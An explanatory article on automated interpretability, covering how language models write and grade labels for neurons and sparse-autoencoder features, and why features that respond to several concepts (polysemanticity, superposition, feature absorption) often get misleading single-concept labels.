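# Single-concept labels for neural network features that respond to several things

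## How are neural network features labelled and how are the labels graded?

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. One model, the explainer, reads passages on which some part of the network is active and writes a short label, such as "legal terms and court case references". Another model, the scorer, uses only the label to predict where that part is active, and the label's grade is the accuracy of those predictions. Researchers rely on this method because modern networks have far more parts than people could inspect by hand. But many parts respond to several unrelated things, or to one thing only under certain conditions, and these parts still receive one simple label, which can get a good grade.

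### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers. Each number is the output of a neuron, which computes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier in the network and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. This output is the neuron's activation on that token. Much of this work began with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total.

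A neuron would be easy to label if it activated strongly whenever the token was "blue" and barely at all otherwise, to use an example from the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Many neurons are harder to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to two or more unrelated concepts. A neuron that responds to only one concept is monosemantic.

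In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied small networks trained on synthetic data and traced the polysemantic neurons in them to what they call superposition. A layer with d neurons can have only d directions at right angles to one another. A network that can use more than d concepts can instead give each one a direction nearly at right angles to the rest. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, so it responds to several concepts. Activity along one direction also leaks a little into others, but this interference does little harm when few concepts occur at once. For example, a passage is seldom about both cats and tax law, so a network loses little by letting the two share a neuron. Superposition remains a hypothesis for full-size language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough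 neurons for every concept.

If superposition is the cause, the remedy is to find the directions and measure the activity along each one. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few units drawn from a large learned set. From an activity vector x the SAE computes c = ReLU(Mx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and M and b are learned. It then rebuilds the vector as x̂ = Mᵀc, a sum of learned directions, each weighted by one entry of c. Training minimises

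‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries of c, which pushes most of them to zero. α sets the balance between the two terms. The learned set is usually much larger than the vector it describes. In *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated labelling fails, an SAE turns the 3,584 numbers that Google's Gemma-2-9b model holds for each token into 16,384 units. Each unit, like each neuron, is a single number whose size varies with the input. The same labelling methods work on both, and the word "feature" can mean either.

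Moving from neurons to SAEs did not solve the labelling problem. Researchers hoped that each SAE feature would stand for one concept, and Cunningham and colleagues did find features that are active only on apostrophes. On average, the labels of their SAE features also scored higher than those of neurons, but the advantage over other ways of choosing directions shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. In their review of the evidence in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) note that SAEs can do well on their training objective and still produce polysemantic features.

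### From activating examples to a label

The labelling procedure dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL and then grade the labels. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe the steps in detail in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*.

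First, the researchers ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest activations, which are called activating examples. The explainer received these as a list, with one token and its activation per line, and wrote a short description. The scorer then used that description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token of excerpts it had not seen. The researchers compared these estimates with the real activations to calculate the score.

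Lee and colleagues changed only the layout of the examples. They used a plain excerpt followed by a list of its most active tokens, which took less than half as many tokens as the original list. This layout led to better labels when GPT-3.5 wrote them, but most of the difference disappeared with the stronger GPT-4. Later pipelines have generally kept the examples as running text, with the active tokens marked.

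According to OpenAI's summary of the first results, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of labels scored poorly. The summary also lists polysemanticity as one of the method's limits, because a neuron that represents many distinct concepts may have no accurate short description.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) adapted the procedure to SAEs. They collected activations over 10 million tokens of web text and showed the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 activating examples of 32 tokens for each feature. In one example, the marked words include "return", "retreat", "circle back" and "regression", and the explainer's label describes prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. The scorer is then given a mixed batch of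 new passages and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature. For this feature, it should pick a passage about needing to go back but not one about frozen pizzas. Writing the labels costs about $200 per million features.

Pipelines from 2025 and 2026 keep this design but vary the models and the numbers of examples and labels. van der Ben and colleagues use Google's Gemini Flash to write and score labels, with GPT-4o-mini as an alternative explainer. The *DECODE* pipeline collects 20 activating examples and three independently written labels per feature, and computes three scores for each label, with Llama as the scorer. Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features and their labels, still applies the 2023 method in its *oai_token-act-pair* setting, with newer models such as GPT-4o. It also stores the results of newer tests, and Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading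 Them*, finds gemini-2.0-flash and llama-3.1-70b among the scorers. *ScopeSAE* (2026) drops the prediction step and has GPT-4o read a feature's top activating contexts, write a description and assign a score from a rubric in the same reply. The score is GPT-4o's judgement of the examples it has just read, and it is not tested on new passages.

### What the scores measure

The simulation score is the original grade. Write a for the feature's real activation on a token and s for the activation that the scorer predicts from the label, with ā and s̄ for their averages. The score is the Pearson correlation over all tokens in the test passages:

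ρ = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²].

The score runs from −1 to 1, and predictions unrelated to the real activations score about 0. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged, so predictions need to match the pattern of activity but not its absolute size. For the first five features in one layer of their SAE, Cunningham and colleagues report scores from −0.11 to 0.57. The label about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19. The highest-scoring label describes activity on the number 5 and weaker activity on personal names and some nouns, so it seems to cover more than one concept.

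A label's score depends heavily on the test passages. The usual choice is a "top-and-random" mixture. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, used five passages with very high activations and five random ones, 640 tokens in total. Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), give two reasons for the mixture. The first is that neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain almost nothing to predict. The second is that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple description, and Bills and colleagues wanted to know how the method would do if polysemanticity were already solved. The standard test was therefore partly designed to set mixed features aside. The notes also describe a more demanding test, which replaces the network's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much its output changes. This test takes a lot of computation, and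 Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation between predicted and real activations instead.

Simulation is still in use. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses simulation scores to select features that are interpretable enough to include in a detector of machine-written text. But simulation needs a prediction for every token, which makes it slow and costly. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with a Llama 70B scorer costs about $3,600 with the cheaper form of simulation, against $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, two tests that need only yes-or-no answers. They also argue that these tests lose little information, because an SAE feature is zero almost everywhere, so knowing whether it is active already accounts for most of its variation.

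In detection, the scorer reads a whole, unmarked passage and answers whether it activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues test each label on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating passages. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the scorer answers whether they fit the label. Designs differ in where they place the wrong marks. EleutherAI, the research group behind this line of work, put them on inactive tokens inside activating passages in its first version, from July 2024. Chen describes the Neuronpedia runs as putting them in passages where the feature is inactive.

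The same label can score very differently on different tests, so saying that a label "scores well" means little without naming the test. One feature in the study by Paulo and colleagues has a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scores 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. In fuzzing, the scorer can check the label against marked words such as "is needed". Detection has no marks, and linking verbs appear in all sorts of sentences, so the scorer has little to go on. Another label, for web addresses that contain query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer has to place the activity on the right part of the address. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation is 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection.

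In the yes-or-no tests, a label acts as a classifier, and precision and coverage measure its mistakes. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that also activate the feature. Coverage, also called recall, is the share of inputs activating the feature that also fit the label. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has high coverage but low precision, because it fits every activating passage and many others. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low coverage, because it fits only activating passages and misses those with "won't".

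F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean. It takes a simple form when a test has equal numbers of active and inactive passages, say n of each. Let r be the coverage and f the share of inactive passages that the label wrongly matches. The label matches rn active passages and fn inactive ones, so its precision is p = r/(r + f). By definition F1 = 2pr/(p + r). The numerator is 2r²/(r + f) and the denominator is r(1 + r + f)/(r + f), which leaves

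F1 = 2r/(1 + r + f).

Many studies instead report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of active passages judged correctly with the share of inactive passages judged correctly. In the same symbols, it is (1 + r − f)/2, and guessing gives 0.5.

The choice between F1 and balanced accuracy can change which label scores higher. Suppose that 60 of 100 active passages contain "don't stop" and 40 contain "won't stop", and that the tester has deliberately chosen inactive passages so that half of the 100 contain "stop" in other settings. If the scorer applies both labels perfectly, the narrow label "don't stop" matches 60% of the active passages and none of the inactive ones (r = 0.6, f = 0), for an F1 of 0.75 and a balanced accuracy of 0.80. The broad label "stop" matches all of the active passages and half of the inactive ones (r = 1, f = 0.5), for an F1 of 0.80 and a balanced accuracy of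 0.75. F1 penalizes missed active passages more than wrong matches, while balanced accuracy penalizes them equally. Real scorers also make mistakes, and Paulo and colleagues found that a smaller scorer gives lower scores, so r and f depend on both the label and the scorer.

### A feature for cats and tax law

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 passages in a corpus of 1,000,000, of which 700 are about cats and 300 are about tax law. Some of the 999,000 passages where it is inactive may also mention cats or taxes. Paulo and colleagues report that most SAE features are active on less than 0.1% of their data, so this feature is active more often than most. A detection test like theirs would draw 100 of the active passages, on average 70 about cats and 30 about tax law, and 100 of the inactive ones.

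Suppose the explainer labels this feature "text about cats" and the label scores well. What can a researcher infer from that score about everything the feature responds to, including tax law?

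## In what ways can one feature respond to several things?

The feature for cats and tax law is active when a passage is about either subject. Other features are active only when two conditions hold at once, respond to a general concept with some exceptions, or respond to different things at different strengths. A feature is compositional if it responds to a logical combination of concepts, such as A or B, A and B, or A except B. The kind of mixture determines what a single-concept label leaves out.

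### Four kinds of mixture

The simplest mixture is a set of unrelated triggers. AISafety.info's introductory article *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron in an image model that activates on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Cats and cars have no known similarity that would explain this. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions another image neuron, which activates on clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. The label "cats" might accurately describe the first neuron's response to cats, but its coverage would be low because it fits none of the cars.

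A conjunction requires two things together. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied a network that recognises scenes in photographs. The best short formula they found for two of its neurons was "living room AND (sofa OR cushion)". The label "sofas and cushions" leaves out the setting, so it also fits a sofa in a shop, where the formula predicts no activity, and this lowers the label's precision. The feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" is a similar case in text.

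Some features respond to a concept except in certain cases. Another neuron in the same network has the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and the label "water" leaves out the exception. This omission matters for predicting the network's behaviour. The neuron contributes strongly to the answer "swimming hole", and when Mu and Andreas coloured the water in a photograph blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto". Several other networks trained on the same photographs made the same mistake.

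Finally, a feature's meaning can change with the strength of its activation. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, describe a neuron that responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks, each in a different range of activation. A second neuron responds to streets at every level, but in more specific contexts as the activation rises. An explainer given only the strongest examples would miss some of the first neuron's concepts and label the second too narrowly.

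### Searching for a formula

Mu and Andreas extended an earlier method, Network Dissection, which gives each neuron the single concept that fits it best. They examined the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network. Their test images came with annotations that show, pixel by pixel, where each of 1,105 concepts appears. They counted a neuron as active on the 0.5% of pixels where its activation was highest. If N is the set of those pixels and L is the set that fits a formula, the formula's score is the intersection over union:

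IoU = |N ∩ L| / |N ∪ L|.

The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. The search begins with the best single concepts, joins each to another concept with AND, OR or AND NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. This shortcut, called beam search, is necessary because there are so many formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, estimate that checking every formula in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

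The average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. For one neuron, Network Dissection gives the label "bullring", which scores 0.05. A three-concept formula scores 0.12 and a ten-concept formula 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excludes football fields, so the neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general, with that exception. Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Scores for that network kept rising past 30 concepts, so a ten-concept formula left something out.

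These formulas still fit the neurons loosely. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the search with three-concept formulas, the average formula covered only 15% of a neuron's most active pixels, and only 18% of the pixels that fit it were active. A low score also makes it easy for the search to add weak terms. Suppose a formula scores I/U, and the search uses OR to add a concept that covers i more active pixels and e more inactive ones. The score becomes (I + i)/(U + e), which is higher whenever i/e > I/U. At a starting score of 0.059, one extra active pixel for every 16 inactive ones is enough to raise it. Beam search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin found that 10–40% of its results were suboptimal when concepts overlapped. A formula is therefore good evidence that a single-concept label is incomplete, but weaker evidence that the neuron responds to each concept in it.

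Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand to find out how many were truly mixed. They judged that 88 (69%) responded to some meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 (31%) responded to at least some unrelated things, such as bookcases and fire stations.

Both the search and this count use only the top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa and colleagues instead divided all of a neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges with a clustering algorithm and searched for a separate formula in each. To make this practical, they first estimated each formula's score and computed the exact score only for the promising ones. This cut the average number of exact computations from 39,656 to 129 and the time per neuron from over an hour to under two minutes.

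In the lowest range of activity, 93% of neurons had formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey". The share fell to 37% in the second range and 1% or less in the top three. The same sort of formula appeared in every range of an untrained network, so La Rosa and colleagues took it to mean that the activity reflects no particular concept. Most moderate activity therefore seems to carry some meaning, and a label based on the strongest examples can miss it.

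Over the full range of activations, La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of 128 neurons to be polysemantic. This is far above Mu and Andreas's 31%, but the test is stricter, because a neuron counts as polysemantic unless the formulas for all five ranges are related. La Rosa and colleagues call the judgement subjective. They also observed that weaker activations often cover the surroundings of the object that causes the strong ones. A neuron with "sky" in a low range and "building" in a high one may therefore be responding to a single scene, so the 85% figure could overstate how many neurons respond to separate concepts.

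### Feature absorption

Training an SAE can create exceptions that have no basis in the model's own concepts. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for SAE features that track the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B, a feature appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", a word the model can spell, and a different feature that responds to variants of "short" is active instead. The paper calls this feature absorption, because the "short" feature has taken over part of the function of the "starts with S" feature.

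The sparsity penalty causes this. Since "short" always starts with S, an SAE with a clean feature for each concept would have to activate both on that word. Let s and w be perpendicular directions of length one for "starts with S" and "short". Rebuilding s + w from the two clean features takes two activations of 1, for a total of 2. If the "short" feature instead points along s + w, also scaled to length one, a single activation of √2 ≈ 1.41 rebuilds the same vector. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is smaller, as long as the "starts with S" feature stays inactive. The SAE can learn this because separate weights determine when a feature is active and what it adds to the reconstruction.

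Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on synthetic data with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean feature for each. When one concept occurred only together with a more common one, the feature for the common concept became inactive exactly when the rarer concept was present.

They also checked that Gemma uses the absorbed information. The "short" feature's direction aligns only about a fifth as well with "starts with S" as the main feature's does, but the feature activates about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. Setting this feature to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than setting any other feature to zero did. After they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, the feature no longer had a significant effect.

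Absorption makes features hard to label accurately because the exceptions never appear among the activating examples. An explainer shown "sun", "salt" and "silver" would reasonably write "words that start with S", since those examples give no sign that the feature doesn't fire on "short". The feature that fires on "short" instead would probably be labelled "the word 'short'", which leaves out the first-letter information that the model also gets from that feature.

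Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the main features are completely inactive and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest, and it does not work in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B. First letters are also a narrow test, although *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts.

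### Why good sparsity and reconstruction can favour mixed features

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, place absorption within a more general trade-off. They describe an SAE by three numbers. The rate is the average number of active features per input, and the distortion is the average squared reconstruction error. The polysemanticity is

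P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − max_ℓ cos²(v̂ᵢ, v_ℓ)),

where m is the number of features, v̂ᵢ is the direction of feature i, and v_ℓ is the true direction of concept ℓ. The term in brackets is 0 for a feature that points along a single concept and 1/2 for one that points halfway between two perpendicular concepts.

Mencattini and colleagues' central claim is that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never improve the best achievable rate at a given distortion, or the best distortion at a given rate. In this general form the claim is almost true by definition, since a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. They use a toy model to study the more informative question of when a stricter limit makes the best rate or distortion worse. Each concept is either present or absent, the concept directions are perpendicular, and each input is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. Features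 can add only whole concepts, so the squared error equals the number of concepts that the reconstruction wrongly omits or adds.

Suppose an SAE has two features to represent three concepts. Out of 100 passages, 20 contain recipes and 18 contain oven temperatures, including 15 that contain both, and 30 are about football. If each feature must stand for one concept, the best choice is to represent recipes and football. The SAE then misses 18 oven temperatures, for a distortion of 0.18, and its rate is 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50. If one feature instead stands for a recipe together with an oven temperature, and is active only when both occur, the SAE misses five recipes and three oven temperatures. Its distortion falls to 0.08 and its rate to 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45, so the mixed SAE is better on both measures.

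The general condition in this case is

p_ij + p_ijk > p_j + p_jk,

where i is the concept that the pure SAE omits, j and k are the two it represents, and each p is the probability that exactly the listed concepts are present. The left side is the probability that i and j occur together, and the right side is the probability that j occurs without i. Merging the two therefore reduces the error when j occurs with i more often than without it. In the example, oven temperatures accompany 15 of the 20 recipes.

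Whether merging helps depends on how often the concepts occur together, and they need not be correlated. If i and j are independent and each occur in 60% of passages, they occur together in 36% and j occurs without i in 24%, so merging still helps.

With a third feature, the SAE in the example could represent every concept separately and make no errors, but its rate would rise to 0.68. For pure features in the toy model, rate and distortion always add up to the average number of concepts per input, which is 0.68 here. A mixed feature can lower this total because one activation accounts for two concepts. Mencattini and colleagues also consider an SAE with one feature for i and j together and another for i without j. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern with "short" and "starts with S".

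Elhage and colleagues describe superposition as mixing concepts that seldom occur together, such as cats and tax law. The toy SAE instead merges recipes with oven temperatures because they often occur together. This kind of mixture is easier to overlook because its activating examples all seem to be about one subject, and a label such as "cooking instructions" would fit them.

It is less certain how far the result applies to real SAEs, because the three-concept example assumes fewer features than concepts, and nobody knows how many concepts a language model has. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that making features purer without raising rate or distortion requires different training data. In *C²R* (2026), an added training term cut an absorption score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.199 to 0.059 while reconstruction fidelity rose slightly, from 0.960 to 0.963. The two findings seem to conflict but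 are compatible, because the theorem concerns the best possible SAE, and an ordinary SAE may have room to improve. A stronger version of the term reduced absorption further, to 0.043, but lowered fidelity to 0.952.

Mencattini and colleagues also used the trade-off to test existing interpretability scores. If one SAE has both a lower rate and a lower distortion than another, they expect the first to be more polysemantic. A score based on labels written by language models ranked such pairs the opposite way 89% of the time in one set of Gemma SAEs. But the theorem doesn't cover pairs of SAEs that fall short of the optimum, so this is only weak evidence against the score.

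### Is "dog or cat" one concept?

Whether a feature is mixed also depends on the chosen level of detail. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a unit that responds to both cats and dogs is monosemantic at the level of mammals but polysemantic at the level of species. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls a neuron "faceted" if its triggers differ but share a meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, and reserves "polysemantic" for neurons with triggers that don't share one, such as dice and poetry. The paper acknowledges that "shared meaning" is subjective.

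In an SAE, the sparsity penalty can affect the level of detail. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse families such as fruit, with apples, bananas and pears as members. Suppose k members occur at once, each differs from the shared family direction by an amount α, and training adds a penalty λ for every active feature. Separate features then cost kλ, while one shared feature costs λ plus an error of α² for each member. The shared feature is cheaper when

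λ > α²k/(k − 1).

The threshold is 2α² for two members and approaches α² for a large family. On synthetic data, the switch from separate features to a shared one came within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings tested. So the same data can produce a feature for apples or a feature for fruit, depending on λ.

One view is that a feature represents a single concept if the things it responds to share a category, whether or not the category has a name. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be recognised in different contexts, even if it has no natural human description. Mu and Andreas found a neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", all of which have vertical rails. Their annotations had no entry for vertical rails, so the search could only list objects that have them. Of the 88 neurons they judged meaningful, 28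 were of this kind, with a common visual pattern but no obvious relation between the words. If these counted as mixed, the share of mixed neurons in the sample would rise from 31% to 53%.

The opposing view is that a category invented after seeing the examples does not make a feature one concept, because almost any list fits some category. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles. "Proper names" covers both but would be a poor label, since the feature is inactive on Plato and Chicago. The same objection applies to "pets" as a label for a feature that is active on dogs and cats but not on hamsters or goldfish.

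This objection suggests a test for unnamed categories, though it does not rule them out. A category should predict the neuron's activity on members that nobody used to come up with it. "Vertical rails" would pass if the neuron were also active on prison bars, for example. "Sports grounds" fails in part for the "bullring" neuron, because it includes football fields. Mu and Andreas identified their categories by inspecting formulas and images, so the categories for the 28 neurons are plausible single concepts that still need this test. Barez and colleagues also require that changing a polysemantic neuron's activation affect the model's behaviour for each of the concepts, which activating examples alone cannot establish.

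Even a category that predicts well may be too broad for some purposes. A feature that is active on every kind of pet fits the label "pets", but using it to detect dogs would produce many false alarms. Zhang and Wang therefore fix a set of concepts at a stated level of detail before judging whether a feature responds to only one of them. This prevents researchers from choosing a convenient category afterwards, but someone still has to choose the set. The method can be applied directly to synthetic data, where the concepts are known. For language models, where nobody can list all the concepts, Zhang and Wang instead test whether a label predicts the feature's activity on new text. They note that the result depends on the level of detail, the test passages, the explainer and the scorer.

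## Why do explainers give one tidy description and rarely decline?

An explainer that reads passages about cats and tax law is more likely to write a single phrase such as "text about cats" than to name both subjects or answer that it finds no consistent pattern. This is partly because of the choice of examples and partly because of the wording of the instructions. Some newer explainers also learn the habit from the labels they train on.

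### Examples that resemble one another

Most pipelines start from the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and these are often very similar. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that this similarity biased their explainer toward the literal wording the passages shared, so they gave it the five strongest passages and five drawn at random from the feature's other activations.

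Suppose the feature for cats and tax law is most active on cats, so the five strongest passages are all about cats. If five passages are instead drawn at random from the activating passages, and each has about a 30% chance of being about tax law, the probability that at least one is about tax law is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. Random examples help much less when the second meaning is rare. If tax law made up only 5% of the activating passages, there would be a 77% chance that none of the five was about it.

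Relying on one corpus narrows the evidence further. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Its final layer represents a sentence with 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. For each neuron, they looked up the ten sentences with the highest activations in each of four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and sentences from novels. For neuron 221, each collection on its own would have supported a neat label. The top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs, those in one of the Wikipedia sets described events on particular dates, and those from the novels described people taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

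Other neurons behaved the same way. Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top examples (80%) and in only 4 of 29 random sets (14%). Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

A pattern among the top sentences is not good evidence that the neuron represents something in particular. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 numbers, and both annotators found patterns in 27 of 33 sets (82%). They attribute this mainly to BERT representing similar sentences with similar numbers, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. Some unusual sentences also recur, such as a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric that was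 among the top ten for 56 neurons. The effect persisted after the researchers removed the most unusual 10% of sentences. The annotators may have contributed too, since some found almost three times as many patterns per set as others.

Some of BERT's directions have a stable meaning. For 915 common words, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether each word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, 23–30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, though this is still far more than chance would produce. So a real trend in one collection may not hold in others.

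The figure of 2.5 patterns may not carry over to SAE features. BERT's neurons summarise whole sentences and nearly always have some positive or negative value, whereas an SAE feature is inactive on almost all tokens. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that the activation ranges of a neuron's top ten sentences in two collections overlapped only 38% of the time. Some of the conflicting patterns may therefore belong to different levels of activation, as with the neuron for windmills, closets and amusement parks.

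A more varied corpus partly solves this problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each set of top examples in the study comes from at least two of them, which makes a consistent pattern more meaningful. But as the paper acknowledges, a neuron's strongest activations could still all come from one kind of text. Choosing top examples separately from each dataset would avoid this.

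### Instructions to the explainer

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, studied a small set of weights they had added to a Qwen model to improve its reasoning. The added weights produce 448 numbers for each token, and an SAE trained on those numbers had about 2,000 usable features. GPT-5-mini read the 64 strongest contexts for each feature and wrote a label of at most ten words. The researchers told it that each neuron looks for "some particular thing" and that features "should have a clear, singular explanation and should be monosemantic". If a feature had no such explanation, GPT-5-mini was supposed to note this within the same ten-word limit.

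GPT-5-mini also rated each feature in the same reply. A 0 meant the feature was specific and clear, a 1 meant it was broad or noisy but the label still fitted every example, and a 2 meant it appeared polysemantic. It gave a 0 to 62% of the SAE features and a 1 to another 22%. For the remaining 16%, roughly 320 features, the ratings indicated that the label did not fit all the examples. Among the original 448 numbers, only 22% received a 0. Ward and colleagues do not report how many of the labels mention a mixture, so anyone who copies the labels without the ratings could lose the warning that a feature appeared polysemantic.

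Zhuo and colleagues gave their explainer, GPT-5.5, more freedom to decline. It could answer "Uninterpretable" instead of writing a label, and it rated its confidence as high, medium or low. Their prompt warned that "Forced labels are worse than honest abstention", but it also told the explainer to find "the single common thread that explains every activation" and to reject any hypothesis that an example contradicts. If a feature responds to cats and tax law, no specific thread connects them. A model that follows these instructions must then choose between a vague label that covers both and "Uninterpretable", even though the feature has two clear meanings. Zhuo and colleagues do not report how often GPT-5.5 declined or gave each confidence rating, so it is unclear whether the freedom to decline made much difference.

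Another prompt from the same study suggests that the wording matters. The model under study, Qwen3-30B-A3B, divides each layer into 128 smaller networks called experts. Zhuo and colleagues first labelled features that each expert mainly drives, then had GPT-5.5 summarise the most common words in those labels in at most nine words. They allowed it to join unrelated themes with "and" and told it not to force one label onto a mixed expert. Its labels included "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness" and "Python competitive programming and Star Wars". The comparison is not a controlled test, because an expert usually drives thousands of features and is more likely to be mixed than a single feature is. But it does show that GPT-5.5 can write a two-part label when the instructions allow one.

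### Explainers that read the feature's direction

Some explainers receive no examples, only the direction that the SAE has learned for the feature. This removes the bias from choosing examples, but training can still lead them to give a single label.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe SAE features of the same model. They inserted a feature's direction at a point where the model would normally receive a word, and trained the model to reproduce the feature's description from Neuronpedia. If v is the direction and E the description, training minimises the average of

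−log p(E | v).

Each feature had one description. The model therefore learns to list several meanings, or to decline, only if the Neuronpedia descriptions do so.

A judge model rated the trained explainer's descriptions of 1,550 new features for similarity to the Neuronpedia descriptions, and they averaged 76 out of 100. The untrained model scored 40, even with the best of five attempts. The trained explainer's descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.45, close to the 0.43 of the Neuronpedia descriptions. When Li and colleagues gave the trained explainer the model's entire activity on a token, which an SAE would normally break down into many features, the explainer still produced one description.

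Training of this kind can also hide uncertainty. Suppose 70% of the training labels for a group of similar directions are "cats" and 30% are "tax law". A well-trained explainer would assign those probabilities to the two answers, but if it always writes the more probable one, it will write "cats" every time.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 models on a similar task, with a prompt that ends "The target concept is:". Before training, they checked the Neuronpedia labels for 200 randomly chosen features of one SAE. For 155 of the features (77.5%), the top examples were too varied to show a coherent pattern. Of the other 45 labels, 23 were accurate and 22 were inaccurate. An explainer that declined whenever it found no coherent pattern would have left most of this sample unlabeled.

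Meng and colleagues then used a judge model to filter the training data. They told it to reject features with unrelated meanings and to give low scores to labels that list different meanings, even if every example matches something on the list. This makes the training data more accurate, but leaves the explainer few, if any, mixed features or examples of declining to learn from. The best model's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set, but the test features had passed the same filter, so the figures don't measure how the model handles mixed features.

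The trained model can still sometimes name two concepts. When Meng and colleagues inserted the directions for exhaustion and deadlines together, it wrote "deadlines and exhaustion". For love and coffee, it wrote "love of coffee", which merges the two into one idea. These are selected examples, and each combines two clean features in equal parts. If a feature responds to either cats or tax law, a merged label such as "taxes on cats" would be misleading, because it describes neither the passages about cats nor those about tax law.

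In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) explained features without any training. They asked Gemma 2B what the word "X" means and replaced the model's internal activity at "X" with the feature's direction, multiplied by a chosen scale. The model gave contradictory explanations if the scale was too low and generic ones if it was too high, for example that "X" means a word or phrase that refers to something specific. The best scale varied by feature.

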